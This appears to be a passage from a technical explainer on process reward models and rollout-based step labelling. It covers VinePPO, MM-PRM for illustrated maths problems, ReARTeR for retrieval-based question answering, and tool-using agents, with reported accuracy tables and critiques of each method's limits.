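A developer who needs fresh rollouts anyway can train the policy on them directly, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) do in *VinePPO*. Standard PPO trains a separate network to predict the value of each partial solution, and the team found its predictions poor on mathematical reasoning. VinePPO replaces that network with value estimates from fresh rollouts of the policy. Each step's advantage, computed from these estimates, determines whether training makes the step more or less likely.

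VinePPO's Monte Carlo values always reflect the current policy, and the policy has no PRM to exploit, though it can still reach a right answer by bad reasoning. In tests of 1.1- and 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO did better than PPO and matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, even though each update took longer.

Fresh rollouts take less computation than a PRM in a short training run, but more in a long one. With the same N and similar solutions, fresh rollouts for one training solution take as many tokens as labelling one solution for a PRM. A run that trains on 512 solutions per update would therefore pass Math-Shepherd's 440,000 labelled solutions after about 860 updates. Each complete relabelling of the PRM's dataset delays this break-even point by another 860 updates.

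A PRM makes more sense than fresh rollouts if several training runs can share it, or if the developer also wants to choose among solutions to problems with unknown answers. VinePPO can't help with that choice because it produces no model that scores steps. Fresh rollouts suit a single run on problems with known answers, particularly if the policy is likely to change a lot.

Long solutions are a problem for both methods. For a solution with 100 steps of 50 tokens, eight rollouts from every step take nearly two million tokens, about 400 times the length of the solution. A developer whose models write solutions this long would have to run rollouts from only a few points in each one.

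### Problems with images

Using rollout labels outside text mathematics requires a program that can check the outcome and a completer that can resume an attempt from the middle, several times from the same state. Text mathematics meets the second requirement because the whole state is the problem and the steps so far, which are trivial to copy.

Rollout labeling needs only a small change to work on mathematics problems with images. *MM-PRM* (2025) applies OmegaPRM's tree search to 10,000 illustrated school problems and includes the image in the prefix of every rollout. The search produced about 747,000 step labels, with a limit of 1,000 rollouts per problem.

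Half of the problems are multiple choice, which makes the outcome check less informative. With four options, a completer that guesses is right 25% of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time. Hard labels would then mark most wrong steps as good. This may partly explain why soft labels did better in the paper's selection test, at 42.8% compared with 37.0%. The multimodal comparison that favoured hard labels tested detection of wrong steps rather than selection.

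The PRM learned from solutions by one policy, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model called MM-Policy. The paper then used it to choose among 16 solutions from that policy and from four other models:

| Policy | School problems, random pick | School problems, PRM | OlympiadBench, random pick | OlympiadBench, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Policy | 33.9% | 42.8% | 15.4% | 24.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 27.0% | 37.8% | 5.2% | 15.3% |
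| InternVL2.5 26B | 28.0% | 38.0% | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 40.3% | 52.4% | 29.6% | 32.7% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 42.2% | 48.8% | 31.0% | 34.7% |

The gains carry over to policies almost ten times as large, but all five policies belong to one family, since MM-Policy is a fine-tuned InternVL model. The baseline is also weak, because picking one of the 16 solutions at random is no better than sampling one solution from the policy. A majority vote would probably have given a large part of these gains without a PRM.

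The rule for combining step scores didn't carry over as well. The table uses the average odds, where a step with score p has odds of p/(1 − p). On MM-Policy's OlympiadBench solutions, the product of the scores did nearly as well, at 22.7%. On the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model's solutions, the product reached only 2.0% and the minimum 2.7%, both below the random pick. This may be because the product and the minimum favour solutions with few steps, and a policy without MM-Policy's training may divide its solutions into steps less consistently. A developer should test the scoring rule again with each new policy.

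### Questions that need retrieval

When a model answers questions by looking up documents, the state includes what it has found. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores these findings in the prefix, where each step contains a sub-question, a decision whether to search, any retrieved text and a conclusion. The documents come from a fixed collection of Wikipedia passages, so a completer can resume with the same evidence. On the live web, the same search might return different pages an hour later.

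The team made five rollouts per prefix and labelled a step good if more than half succeeded. If every rollout from the bare question failed, they used GPT-4o as the completer instead, and they dropped the question if GPT-4o never succeeded either. This keeps more hard questions but mixes labels from completers of very different strength.

The outcome check is the weak point. During labelling, a program counted an answer as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in its text, so an answer that mentioned the right name but concluded with another would count as a success. For the final tests, the team also had GPT-4o judge the answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several documents, an older method called IRCoT scored 49.2% on the text check and 11.4% with GPT-4o as judge. The gap was much smaller for ReARTeR with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 55.4% and 53.4%, but with an 8-billion-parameter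 Llama model the scores were 47.0% and 36.4%.

The next table uses GPT-4o's verdicts, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

| Question set | Ordinary retrieval | ReARTeR, one candidate per step | ReARTeR, best of three per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.2% | 49.2% | 53.4% |
| Bamboogle | 32.8% | 52.2% | 54.4% |
| HotpotQA | 45.0% | 47.4% | 50.6% |
| Musique | 18.8% | 27.2% | 30.2% |

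Using the PRM to choose among three candidates adds two to four points. On three of the four sets, a single candidate already gave most of the improvement over ordinary retrieval, so that improvement probably comes largely from splitting the question and searching repeatedly. The PRM also affects the results with a single candidate, because the system revises a step that gets a low score.

ReARTeR also relabels steps as the policy changes. In each of three rounds, the updated Llama model made new rollouts, which gave about 28,000 step labels for its next round of training. Accuracy rose over the rounds on the four question sets the team tested. The PRM that scored steps during the search stayed the same, unlike in AlphaMath.

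### Agents that use tools

AlphaMath's policy solves problems partly by writing Python code, and each step in the prefix includes the code's output. A completer can read that output and continue, but if its new code uses a variable from an earlier step, the developer has to restore the interpreter's memory or rerun the earlier code.

A solution can also reach the right final answer when its tool calls fail. In one AlphaMath solution, the task was to sum all the positive integers whose least common multiple with 20 is 60. Every piece of code ended in an error, but the model still gave the correct answer, 126. AlphaMath removed solutions like this from the training data, though a check of the final answer alone would have kept them.

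Repeating a calculation is harmless, but many of an agent's actions have lasting effects. An agent that edits files needs a fresh copy of them for every rollout. Eight rollouts that start just before an agent sends an email could send eight emails, which can't be unsent.

Simulated environments avoid this problem. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), Choudhury trained PRMs on rollouts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where a program can check whether the agent has reached its goal. On these tasks, agents with 3 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o. This is encouraging for tasks with a good simulator, but live websites and company databases rarely have one.

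When an agent can't resume a task partway through, the developer can run whole tasks from the start and label every step of a run with its final result, as Xu and colleagues did for mathematics. This still requires a checkable outcome and many attempts at each task. Labeling steps with a judge requires neither, but the developer needs to check the judge's labels, as PRO-Step did for search agents.
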